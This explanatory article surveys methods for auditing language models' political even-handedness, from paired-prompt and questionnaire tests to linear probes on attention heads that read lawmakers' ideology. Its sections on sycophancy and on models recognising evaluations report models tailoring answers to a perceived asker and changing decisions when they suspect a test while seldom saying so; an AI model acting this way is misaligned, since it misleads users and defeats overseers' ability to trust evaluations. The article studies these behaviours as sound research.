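# Auditing a language model's political even-handedness from its internal representations

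## What an audit of political even-handedness measures, outside and inside a model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them about elections, taxes, abortion and politicians. A model is politically even-handed if it treats comparable requests, views and figures from opposing political sides with equal quality, depth and willingness. An audit tries to measure how far a particular model falls short of that.

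Most audits are output tests, which use only the text a model produces. For instance, the auditor may send paired prompts, which make the same request once from the left and once from the right, and compare the answers. A representation audit instead examines the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, looking for unequal handling of parties, ideologies and politicians. This might reveal an imbalance that output tests miss, because developers train chatbots to sound balanced. But "imbalance" has no agreed meaning for the inside of a model, and several of the possible meanings have little to do with how the model treats anybody.

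### Even-handedness, accuracy, silence and the middle

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants its models to treat opposing viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other fails this standard. Anthropic also wants its models to be factually accurate and not to volunteer political opinions, and it acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides bias into five behaviours: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI adds that framing and selection can introduce bias even when every fact is correct. Conversely, a model could treat both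 parties equally while inventing statistics for each.

A pair of requests shows how these aims differ. Suppose Ann wants an op-ed for a carbon tax and Bob wants one against it, and both ask for a sentence on how much of the warming since 1950 humans have caused. An even-handed model writes two equally forceful op-eds. An accurate model tells both Ann and Bob that humans have caused nearly all of the warming, although this suits Ann's piece better than Bob's. A model tuned to the midpoint of public opinion would give a false figure somewhere between what left-leaning and right-leaning voters believe. A model with no opinions can still write both op-eds, but if a developer enforced silence by having it decline them, it would express no opinions and neither user would get any help.

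Now let Bob insist that his op-ed deny the warming altogether. The accurate model corrects Bob and has nothing to correct for Ann, so a grader who merely counts caveats will record a bias against the right. (Had Ann wanted to say that the planet will be uninhabitable in ten years, she would have earned a correction too.)

Beyond inaccuracy, the midpoint's deeper problem is that it is not neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that moderate views are themselves a political position, so no point on the spectrum is neutral, and that doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They treat refusal as one of several approximations to neutrality, one that is fair to all viewpoints but doesn't help the person asking. Presenting every reasonable view is more helpful but risks making weak claims seem as credible as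 strong ones. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, argued that the three could not all be achieved together, and gave up neutrality of effect as unattainable.

Even-handedness avoids some of this difficulty because it compares two treatments. An auditor can ask whether Ann and Bob got equally good help without first deciding where the political centre lies. Aim is harder to audit because, as Fisher and colleagues observe, nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's true intent. A representation audit is appealing partly because it seems to reveal a machine's intent in a way that is impossible with a person. But activations are not intentions, and a left-right scale drawn through them needs a zero point, so the auditor again has to decide where the centre lies.

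### Reading and changing activations

Llama 3.1 8B is a model from the company Meta whose parameters anyone can download. It passes text through a stack of 32 layers. At each layer, for each piece of text, the model computes an activation, which in this case is a list of 4,096 numbers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the design, every layer adds its own contribution to a running total, so the activation at layer k is

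h = h₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

where h₀ encodes the input and each c is what one layer adds. Some researchers read the running total. Others read a component within a layer, such as an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text.

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. If w is a list of numbers of the same length as h, scaled so that its own length is one, then the position of h along w is the projection

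s = w · h

which means: multiply each number in w by the matching number in h, and add up the products. When w runs from left to right, s is the partisan score, and a positive score means Republican or conservative. Nothing guarantees that a property as untidy as partisanship lies along a straight line. Barez and colleagues regard the idea as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others.

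To find w, researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a property from activations:

prediction = g(w · h + b)

Researchers choose the weights w, and usually a constant b, so that the predictions fit a set of labelled examples. The function g depends on the kind of label. For a numerical label, such as a lawmaker's place on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), g leaves its input unchanged, and a common method is ridge regression, which picks the w that minimises Σ(y − w · h)² + λ‖w‖². The λ term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less able to memorise its examples. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) fitted their probes this way, without a constant, in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. For a label with two values, such as a party, the usual choice is logistic regression, where the predicted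 probability that a text is Republican is 1/(1 + e^−(w·h+b)).

A probe with thousands of weights can score well just because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. If the difference is small, the real probe's accuracy came from its flexibility.

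A sparse autoencoder needs no political labels. It is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ d₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d after the constant d₀ is the direction of one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so most of the z's are zero. Features come without names, so a researcher labels each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and deciding what they have in common. A researcher who is looking for politics may well see it in those texts.

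All of this only observes. To learn whether a direction affects what the model writes, researchers intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation while the model is writing, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along w:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (w · h)w

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push goes along the direction or against it. If steering reliably changes the text, the direction can influence the text. This is limited evidence, because a push may disturb several features at once or move the activation to a value it would never take in ordinary use. A null result from ablation is also limited evidence, since a model may store the same information in more than one place.

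### Partisan text, knowledge of politics, and favour

The labels on a probe's training examples limit what its success can show. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled by the author's party. Such a probe detects whether a passage reads like something a Republican or a Democrat would post. Kim and colleagues gave their models the names of lawmakers and predicted each one's voting record from the activations, which tests whether the activations contain knowledge of a person's politics. A model can also have such knowledge about its user. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B texts that people had written online and asked them which party each writer leaned towards, with a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

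A model is politically biased only if it favours one side, meaning that it treats that side better than the other. Partisan text and knowledge of politics are not bias in themselves, and a model needs that knowledge to be even-handed. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, and a model can't do that if it can't tell a conservative argument from a progressive one. High probe accuracy is therefore, if anything, a sign of the model's competence.

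A model that has inferred Bob's politics can flatter him or give him worse answers, and Tam reasonably worries in *The Amplifying Mirror* that the same question will bring different answers to different people. But every capable model has this capacity, so the capacity alone isn't evidence of favour, and an auditor has to show that the model's treatment of users actually changes. A model can also favour one side without knowing anything about the user, for example if its training data contained better essays for that side than for the other.

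The presence of information in the activations also does not show that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), which used small networks and artificial data, probes recovered a property at better than chance even when the researchers had added it to the data as random noise that was useless for the network's task. In Tam's results, the Llama model named the party of a tweet's author correctly 64.4 per cent of the time when asked directly. Given one random Republican tweet and one random Democratic tweet, the probe would order them correctly about 94 per cent of the time. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because many tweets have no political content, and a direct answer must name a party while a probe can place the tweet near the middle. The rest is information in the activations that does not appear in the model's direct answers. Tam assumes that the model uses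 this information implicitly, in framing and tone, but the probe alone cannot establish that.

### Four ways the inside can be unequal

Any favouritism inside a model must appear as a difference between the political sides. Four such differences have reasonably clean definitions. In each formula below, a positive value points to the political right.

The offset is the distance between a model's average partisan score and a justified neutral point n:

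offset = average(w · h) − n

It is the easiest of the four to compute and the easiest to get wrong, because everything hangs on n.

A valence gap needs a different direction, g, which runs from bad to good and which a researcher might obtain from a probe trained on praise and blame. The auditor then takes pairs of politicians from opposing parties, matched for office and prominence, and averages the difference:

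valence gap = average over pairs of [g · h(Republican) − g · h(Democrat)]

This comes closest to the everyday idea of liking one side more, but its weak point is how the pairs are matched. If one member of a pair went to prison for fraud, an accurate model should have a gap between the two. Also, g may reflect the tone of a politician's newspaper coverage, which is also knowledge of a reputation rather than favour.

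A detail gap exists when the model represents one side's views more accurately than the other's. Let the error for a side be the average distance between the positions a probe predicts for its politicians or groups and the positions they really hold:

detail gap = error(left) − error(right)

A probe might spread Democrats correctly from moderate to radical but bunch all Republicans at one spot. Even without hostility, this could matter more to users than an offset would, because a model with an imprecise picture of one side is likely to produce a caricature when someone asks for that side's best case. Still, a high error is only a reason to investigate further. Barez and colleagues caution against inferring from a weak probe that the information is absent, and the probe may have been trained on fewer good examples from one side.

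The steering gap compares the effects of equal pushes. If r(α) is the slant that readers assign to the text after a push of strength α, with higher numbers more conservative, then

steering gap = |r(+α) − r(0)| − |r(−α) − r(0)|

In one of Tam's experiments, steering the model left and right clearly did not have opposite effects. The model completed "Repealing Obamacare would" with an argument against repeal in both cases. A single prompt is weak evidence, and the rating scale alone can create a gap between the sizes of the two effects, because text that starts at 3 on a scale of 1 to 7 can move down only two points but up four.

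### An offset made by a bad neutral point

In this invented example, activations have only two dimensions: the partisan content of a text (left negative, right positive) and its formality. An auditor collects posts by politicians. Republicans in this collection happen to write more formally, so the average Republican post sits at (2, 1.5) and the average Democratic post at (−2, −1.5). The difference between the averages is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the auditor's left-right direction is w = (0.8, 0.6). This direction partly measures formality. The auditor treats the midpoint between the two averages, which scores 0, as neutral.

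| Text (all numbers invented) | Partisan content | Formality | Partisan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Republican post | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average Democratic post | −2 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Model A, answers on politics | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Model A, recipes and repair guides | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Model B, answers on politics | −2.25 | 3 | 0 |

Model A's political answers have no partisan content but are formal, as a chatbot's answers tend to be, so they score 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Measured from zero, that offset is nearly three quarters of the way to the average Republican post and would look like a strong Republican lean. Model A's recipes also score 1.8. They share the register of the political answers and contain no politics, so using them as the neutral point gives an offset of 1.8 − 1.8 = 0.

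The bad neutral point can also hide a lean. Model B writes just as formally, and its content is further left than the average Democratic post. Its score is 0.8 × (−2.25) + 0.6 × 3 = 0, so the careless auditor passes it as balanced. Measured from a neutral point of 1.8, its offset is −1.8.

Something like Model A exists. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) measured a rightward offset in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct although its answers were balanced, and attributes most of the offset to the tweets used for the measurement. An auditor cannot see directly when formality has been confused with politics, because the model's representations have thousands of dimensions and none is labelled "formality". A probe's built-in zero is not much help as a neutral point. In a logistic probe, the dividing line between the parties moves with the share of Republican texts in the training data, and a projection that leaves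 out the constant b does not have its zero on that line. Comparing answers to matched requests from left and right also requires a neutral point. Ann's op-ed for the carbon tax ought to score further left than Bob's against it, so an auditor needs some neutral point n to say that one of them went further from neutral than the other.

So n has to come from comparison texts, and the auditor has to defend the choice of texts to people in both parties. Output tests have a milder version of this problem. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate the objectivity it wants do not score zero on its bias scale.

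### When an internal asymmetry matters

Auditors might use internal measurements to detect signs of unequal treatment in situations that output tests don't cover. A serious argument for testing only outputs is that an internal asymmetry harms users only if it changes the answers they get, and an output test could in principle catch such a change. But an output test covers only the prompts someone thought to write. OpenAI's has about 500 questions, while chatbot users ask about things no auditor has listed, hold long conversations, and inadvertently reveal who they are.

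Experiments are needed to determine when an internal asymmetry reveals something about the treatment of users that the outputs do not. An auditor who claims to have found such a case should be able to name requests nobody has tried yet, predict which side will get worse help, and then test the prediction by sending them.

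## Paired-prompt tests and what they can miss

How much a representation audit could add depends on how much output tests already catch. Paired prompts are the natural output test to start with, because a US federal memo cites them as a way to check a model's neutrality and Anthropic has published its prompts and grader instructions, so outsiders can see what earns a high score.

### Anthropic's 1,350 pairs

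For its test of November 2025, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One pair, for instance, is about Democratic and Republican health care policies. The prompts cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes, assessments of evidence and questions about the model's own opinion. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness: whether both requests got helpful answers of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
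- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a caveat or a "however".
- Refusals: whether the model declined to help.

The grader reaches its verdict in a slightly unusual way. As Anthropic explains in an appendix, the test uses the probabilities that Sonnet 4.5 assigns to its next word, with a confidence threshold, and not just the word it would write. The results are then averages in which every pair counts equally, so the headline figure is roughly

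even-handedness score = pairs judged even-handed ÷ all pairs

This score doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that fails 81 of the 1,350 pairs gets 94 per cent whether all 81 failures disadvantage conservatives or are split about evenly between the two sides. The other two measures are also overall rates rather than differences between the sides. Someone who wants to know which way a model leans has to read the failed pairs.

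The 2025 results are dated, but they show what the test could distinguish. Even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers, compared with 35 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, 34 for Grok 4 and 31 for Llama 4. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9 per cent, while Grok 4 hardly ever refused.

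The scores are not fully comparable because Anthropic ran the Claude models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt includes instructions to behave in much the way that earns a high score on the test, and Anthropic found that such prompts can noticeably change even-handedness. The scores therefore reflect the products as configured more than the underlying models.

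A Claude model grading other Claude models could be biased, so Anthropic repeated the grading on a subsample with other graders. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on about 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed nine pairs in ten at random would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of them.

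The two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one user got only a polite remark that the issue is complex, or in which both users got help but one answer was clearly better argued. Claude marked such pairs as failures. The graders had the same written instructions but applied different standards of equal treatment, so Llama's 66 per cent partly reflects Claude's stricter standard.

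Scores have since risen close to the maximum. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), Anthropic announced on 14 October 2026 that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had each scored 99 per cent. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run site and a weak source. It found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as "slightly more even-handed on political prompts" than Opus 5, which is consistent with a small gain. The site also ran its own test of 36 pairs, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is compatible with a true rate from about 82 to 98 per cent.

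*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran Anthropic's prompt pairs on other companies' models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 90, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82 and Grok 4.3 scored 53. An earlier Grok model had scored 96 when Anthropic ran the test. Either xAI's model changed a great deal or the score depends heavily on the test set-up, and we can't tell which from these two scores alone.

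### Questionnaires and open questions

An older kind of output test gives the model a political questionnaire and makes it choose from fixed answers. The best-known example, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into an economic and a social coordinate. Researchers also use questionnaires designed for voters. In a Danish study described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave popular chatbots a candidate test from the 2022 general election and found that their answers placed them at or left of the centre.

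A model's coordinates on the Compass depend heavily on how one asks the questions. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight open-weight models (models anyone can download) in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their coordinates changed significantly with the phrasing of the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model could reason in free text before choosing. Repetition seems to matter less. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models the same survey questions four times, and most questions got the same answer each time.

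A score near the centre is also ambiguous. Debevc and colleagues shuffled the options so that a model answering at random, or always picking the first option, averages exactly (0, 0). Such a model can be mistaken for a moderate one. A model that always agrees, however, scores right of centre, because agreement is right-wing on 36 propositions and left-wing on 20, by Törnberg and Schimmel's count. On their scale from −2 to 2, where plain agreement counts as one point, agreeing with all 62 propositions gives a score of (36 − 20)/62 ≈ 0.26 to the right.

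In June 2026, Washington Post reporters put open-ended questions about controversial political topics to six chatbots and checked whether the answers presented left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, reported for Fox News that ChatGPT leaned left 80 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that DeepSeek gave only the left's side 70 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 per cent of the time. Even Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers position as conservative, leaned left more often than not.

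These results can differ from the paired-prompt scores because the two tests measure different behaviours. GPT-5.5 (the model the Post tested) and Gemini 3.1 Pro were one point apart on Anthropic's pairs but at opposite ends of the Post's ranking. Suppose a model writes equally forceful op-eds for Ann, who wants a carbon tax, and Bob, who doesn't. Then Carla asks it whether a carbon tax is a good idea, and it gives her only the case in favour. That model would pass the paired-prompt test and fail the Post's. Another model might give Carla a careful survey of both sides but write Bob a weaker op-ed than Ann's, which would reverse the results. An auditor who ran only one of the tests would miss one model's failure.

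Accuracy complicates the Post's measure further, since "both sides" is the worse answer when one side has its facts wrong.

### Differences in tone

A model can help both sides and still describe one more kindly. Phan and colleagues call this covert political bias, and they test for it with 50 pairs of counterpart subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They ask the model to argue for and against each subject. In one example, GPT-5.5 answered a request to criticise Christianity with a ten-point list of harms. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a more guarded critique of particular laws and movements.

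Two language-model judges score the answers. One reads both answers together, looks for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as selective caveats or unrepresentative examples, and rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The average of these ratings is called Sentiment Consistency. The other judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the average is called Helpfulness Consistency. The second name is misleading because the calculation doesn't compare the two sides, so a model that is always partially helpful to both gets a middling score even though it is perfectly consistent.

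| Model | Anthropic's pairs | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

All the figures are from Phan and colleagues. GPT-5.5 and Gemini do well on Anthropic's pairs and badly on tone, which is decent evidence that a model can score high on even-handedness and still use slanted rhetoric. The evidence is limited because the two tests differ in their prompts as well as their grading. Ann and Bob want opposite things said about the same tax, but Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so the Obama and Reagan pair has the same matching problem as the valence gap.

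Phan and colleagues also trained the asymmetry away, or much of it. They took Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, on roughly 500 prompts for tone and 500 for helpfulness. For each tone topic they first generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning anchor text. A judge placed every new answer between the anchors on a scale from 1 to 5, with the highest reward at 3, and the reward was a product:

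reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the two parts of the reward are multiplied, an answer that hedges gets little reward even if it is balanced. If they were added, a model could get the full reward for balance by hedging every answer. On the helpfulness prompts, the reward depended on helpfulness alone.

After this training, Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6 to 95.1, both higher than for any of the larger commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged the final results, so the gains did not come merely from learning to satisfy the training judge. The model also improved on Anthropic's pairs, whose prompts are quite different. Instructions alone were less effective. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published even-handedness prompt, tone became more consistent but helpfulness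 fell by about as much.

The scale's weak point is its midpoint, 3. If the left-wing anchors are milder than the right-wing ones, the midpoint sits too far to the right, and the model learns to treat that position as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and checked anchors from several models before choosing. The neutral point of a partisan score has the same problem, which arises here even though this method doesn't examine activations.

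### Answers fitted to the person asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether it distorts political audits by asking models survey questions and changing only what the asker said about themselves. They collected 30,990 answers from six 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Pew Research Center had already recorded how Democrats and Republicans answer most of the questions, so the researchers could check which group a model's answers were closer to.

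When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 most partisan questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, with drops of 28 to 62 percentage points for individual models. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised the share only to between 85 and 93 per cent.

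Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already assume an unnamed asker is progressive. When asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' answer 75 per cent of the time, close to the 87 per cent for a declared progressive. When asked to describe the asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 per cent of answers, often citing the multiple-choice format. On this account, part of the left lean in political audits comes from models fitting their answers to the academics they assume are asking.

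The experiment supports part of this. It leaves little doubt that the models shift their answers towards a conservative asker's views, although the opening sentence may also work as a hint to play a conservative, as Törnberg and Schimmel partly concede. The claim about the unnamed asker is shakier. If the models lean left because they assume an academic is asking, their answers should move a long way when someone else asks. On the 30 most partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel found that the answers moved right by only 0.035 on their distance measure for an "ordinary American" and 0.032 for a retiree, and barely moved for a student. The conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. So most of the lean does not come from assuming an academic is asking, unless the models assume that ordinary Americans and retirees want progressive answers too.

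They also point out that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80, and take this as a sign of accommodation. But there are only six models, and how far each one moved is calculated from its starting position, so some positive correlation would appear even if the models' final positions were unrelated to their starting positions.

A paired-prompt test can't easily detect flattery, because a model that flatters both users in a pair equally shows no difference in treatment. A questionnaire score is also a poor guide to what the model will tell a user who says they are conservative, if the model wasn't told who was asking when it took the questionnaire.

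### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave better because it suspects it is being evaluated. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has tracked this across several generations of Claude. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, gives the institute's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent. In the latest testing, for the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

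A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if it doesn't change what the model does. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators used interpretability tools to look for cases where the suspicion affected a decision. They found it in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

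None of these numbers comes from a political test, so they establish only a possibility. Political tests probably differ in how easy they are to spot. A 62-item questionnaire with lettered options is conspicuous, as the models' guesses about pollsters confirm. A request for an op-ed about a carbon tax looks like an ordinary user request and doesn't reveal the test on its own. Seeing 1,350 such requests side by side might reveal it, but in a single-turn test the model sees them one at a time.

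### Prompts nobody wrote

Anthropic lists the main limitations of its test. The test focuses on current US politics, looks at one answer to a short prompt, and weights all topics equally, regardless of how much voters care about them. A single-turn test would miss a case that Phan and colleagues describe, in which a user inadvertently reveals a political opinion and the quality of help changes many turns later.

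Another omission is politics between countries. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models treat different countries, using scenarios in which one country commits a possible violation of international law against another. Each pair of prompts swapped the two countries' names and kept everything else the same. Seven open-weight models were given 5,600 such pairs, with tasks such as classifying the act or defending the aggressor. A judge scored each pair of answers from 0 to 3 on five kinds of inconsistency, including loaded language and the assignment of responsibility, for a total between 0 and 15.

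Two long answers always differ somewhat, so a raw score is hard to interpret. Abboud and colleagues therefore ran the same scenarios with invented countries and with pairs like France and Germany that have no recent conflict, and subtracted:

disparity = average score (countries in conflict or tension) − average score (controls)

The result was positive for all seven models, ranging from 0.50 for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5 122B. In some models, much of the disparity came from refusing the task or rejecting the scenario as false for only one of the two countries. A model could treat the two countries this differently and still get a perfect score on prompts about American health care.

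### The case for better output tests

Most of these gaps are faults of particular tests, and an auditor can fix them without examining the model's internals. Abboud and colleagues' controls would improve Anthropic's test by showing how often nonpolitical pairs fail. Reporting which side lost in each failed pair would show the direction of any bias. Adding a grader for rhetoric would catch much of what Phan and colleagues found, and Törnberg and Schimmel recommend routinely varying the asker's identity. Running 1,350 pairs with three kinds of asker in 14 languages comes to 56,700 pairs, a manageable number for a language model to grade, though a lot for people. Output tests also work on models whose activations the developer keeps private.

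A representation audit can also miss bias that appears only on prompts nobody wrote, because a model has activations only while it processes text, and someone has to choose that text.

Models can recognize that they are being tested, and this is the gap that better prompts are least certain to close. Auditors can make prompts more realistic, perhaps by borrowing them from real conversations, but models are also getting better at telling tests from real use. Opus 4.6 mentioned its awareness of being tested in one interaction out of about 43, so someone reading only its answers would usually have missed it.

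## Reading lawmakers' ideology from a model's attention heads

A researcher who wants to read a model's politics from its activations needs cases where the right answer is already known. Kim and colleagues used members of the US Congress, whose votes are public record. As far as they knew, nobody had looked for a left-right direction inside a language model before. Several later studies have copied their design.

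The labels are DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists compute from roll-call votes. As Nourji (2026) explains in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a Brown University thesis, the method looks for the positions that best reproduce the recorded votes, so members who usually vote together are placed closer than members who rarely agree. The first dimension is the liberal–conservative scale from −1 to 1. The method ignores speeches and the content of the bills. If a left-wing Democrat votes against a compromise because it is too weak, her vote matches those of Republicans who think it too strong, and this pulls her score towards the centre.

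### A probe for every head

Kim and colleagues used the 552 people with a score for the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), including replacements, non-voting delegates and the president. They asked a model to generate a statement by each person, described as "a politician in the United States", and supplied the start of the answer, "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at that point, before the model had written anything.

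They did this with three chat models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, which is Llama 2 with further training. Each model has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,024 heads in total, and each head produces 128 numbers. They fitted a separate ridge probe to each head. To test the probes, they split the lawmakers at random into two halves, fitted on one half and predicted the scores of the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They scored each probe by the rank correlation between the predicted and true order of the lawmakers, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

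| Model | Best head | Average of 32 best heads | Best non-linear probe | Shuffled scores | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.152 | 0.798 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.838 | 0.140 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.872 | 0.156 | 0.720 |

Many individual heads in the middle layers, roughly layers 10 to 20, reached about 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads helped a little. The non-linear probes, small neural networks that could have found a curved arrangement, did about as well as the linear probes, so a straight line seems to be an adequate description.

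To make the shuffled scores, the researchers assigned the real scores to the wrong lawmakers, then fitted the probes again. The resulting correlation of 0.15 is about what chance would produce. With 276 lawmakers in each half, a chance correlation averaged over both halves has a standard deviation of roughly 0.04, and the highest correlation among 1,024 heads should be about three standard deviations above zero. The probes fitted to the real scores have far higher correlations.

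### How much of it is party

A correlation of 0.85 sounds like detailed knowledge of 552 people's politics, but much of it could come from knowing which party each person belongs to. Suppose the parties are equal in size and every Republican scores to the right of every Democrat, which is close to the truth for this Congress. Then three quarters of the variance in the lawmakers' ranks lies between the parties and one quarter lies within them. A probe that separates the parties perfectly has a rank correlation of

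ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

where r is the average rank correlation within a party. A probe that ordered each party's members at random would still score 0.75. The best heads' scores correspond to an r of about 0.4, and the 32-head averages to about 0.5. So the probes do have some idea of who is moderate and who is radical within a party, but it is a fairly rough one.

In another check, Kim and colleagues replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the order of the lawmakers. The probes did worse, as expected, but the best heads still reached 0.53 to 0.56. Party probably explains this too, because the scrambled scores still separate the parties fairly well. A typical Democrat at −0.4 becomes sin(−4) ≈ 0.76, and a typical Republican at 0.5 becomes sin(5) ≈ −0.96.

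This is a serious limitation for an audit, because the offset an auditor is looking for in a chatbot's answers is likely to be small. A probe that can tell Rand Paul from Elizabeth Warren may be useless for telling whether an essay is slightly left or slightly right of centre. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) found a similar weakness in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Left, centre and right texts lined up in roughly that order along one direction, but the centre texts also spread out at right angles to it, which the study interprets as uncertainty near the midpoint. A pooled correlation also hides any difference in detail between the parties. Computing r separately for Democrats and Republicans would show whether the probe orders one party's members better than the other's.

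### Names and reputations

The models might have memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, which are widely available online. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the lawmaker probes, without refitting them, to prompts about 400 popular news outlets. They requested a statement from a US news source and began the answer with "[outlet] reported that". They then compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score articles. The correlations between predictions and ratings were 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720.

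News outlets have no voting records in Congress, so the probes' results on them could not have come from a memorised list of lawmakers' scores. This is good evidence that the probes found something more general, but that could still be reputation. The training data must contain many descriptions of Fox News as conservative, just as it does of Republican senators, and a direction for "things people call conservative" would pass the tests on both lawmakers and outlets.

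As a control, Nourji tested how well probes could predict a lawmaker's score from the name alone. The prompt asked the model to reverse the characters in the name, a nonpolitical task, and new probes were trained on the resulting activations. The best heads reached 0.771 in Llama 2, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.692 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833 with the original political prompt. By the formula above, the spelling-task results are about what decent knowledge of party would yield, and the political prompt adds the rest.

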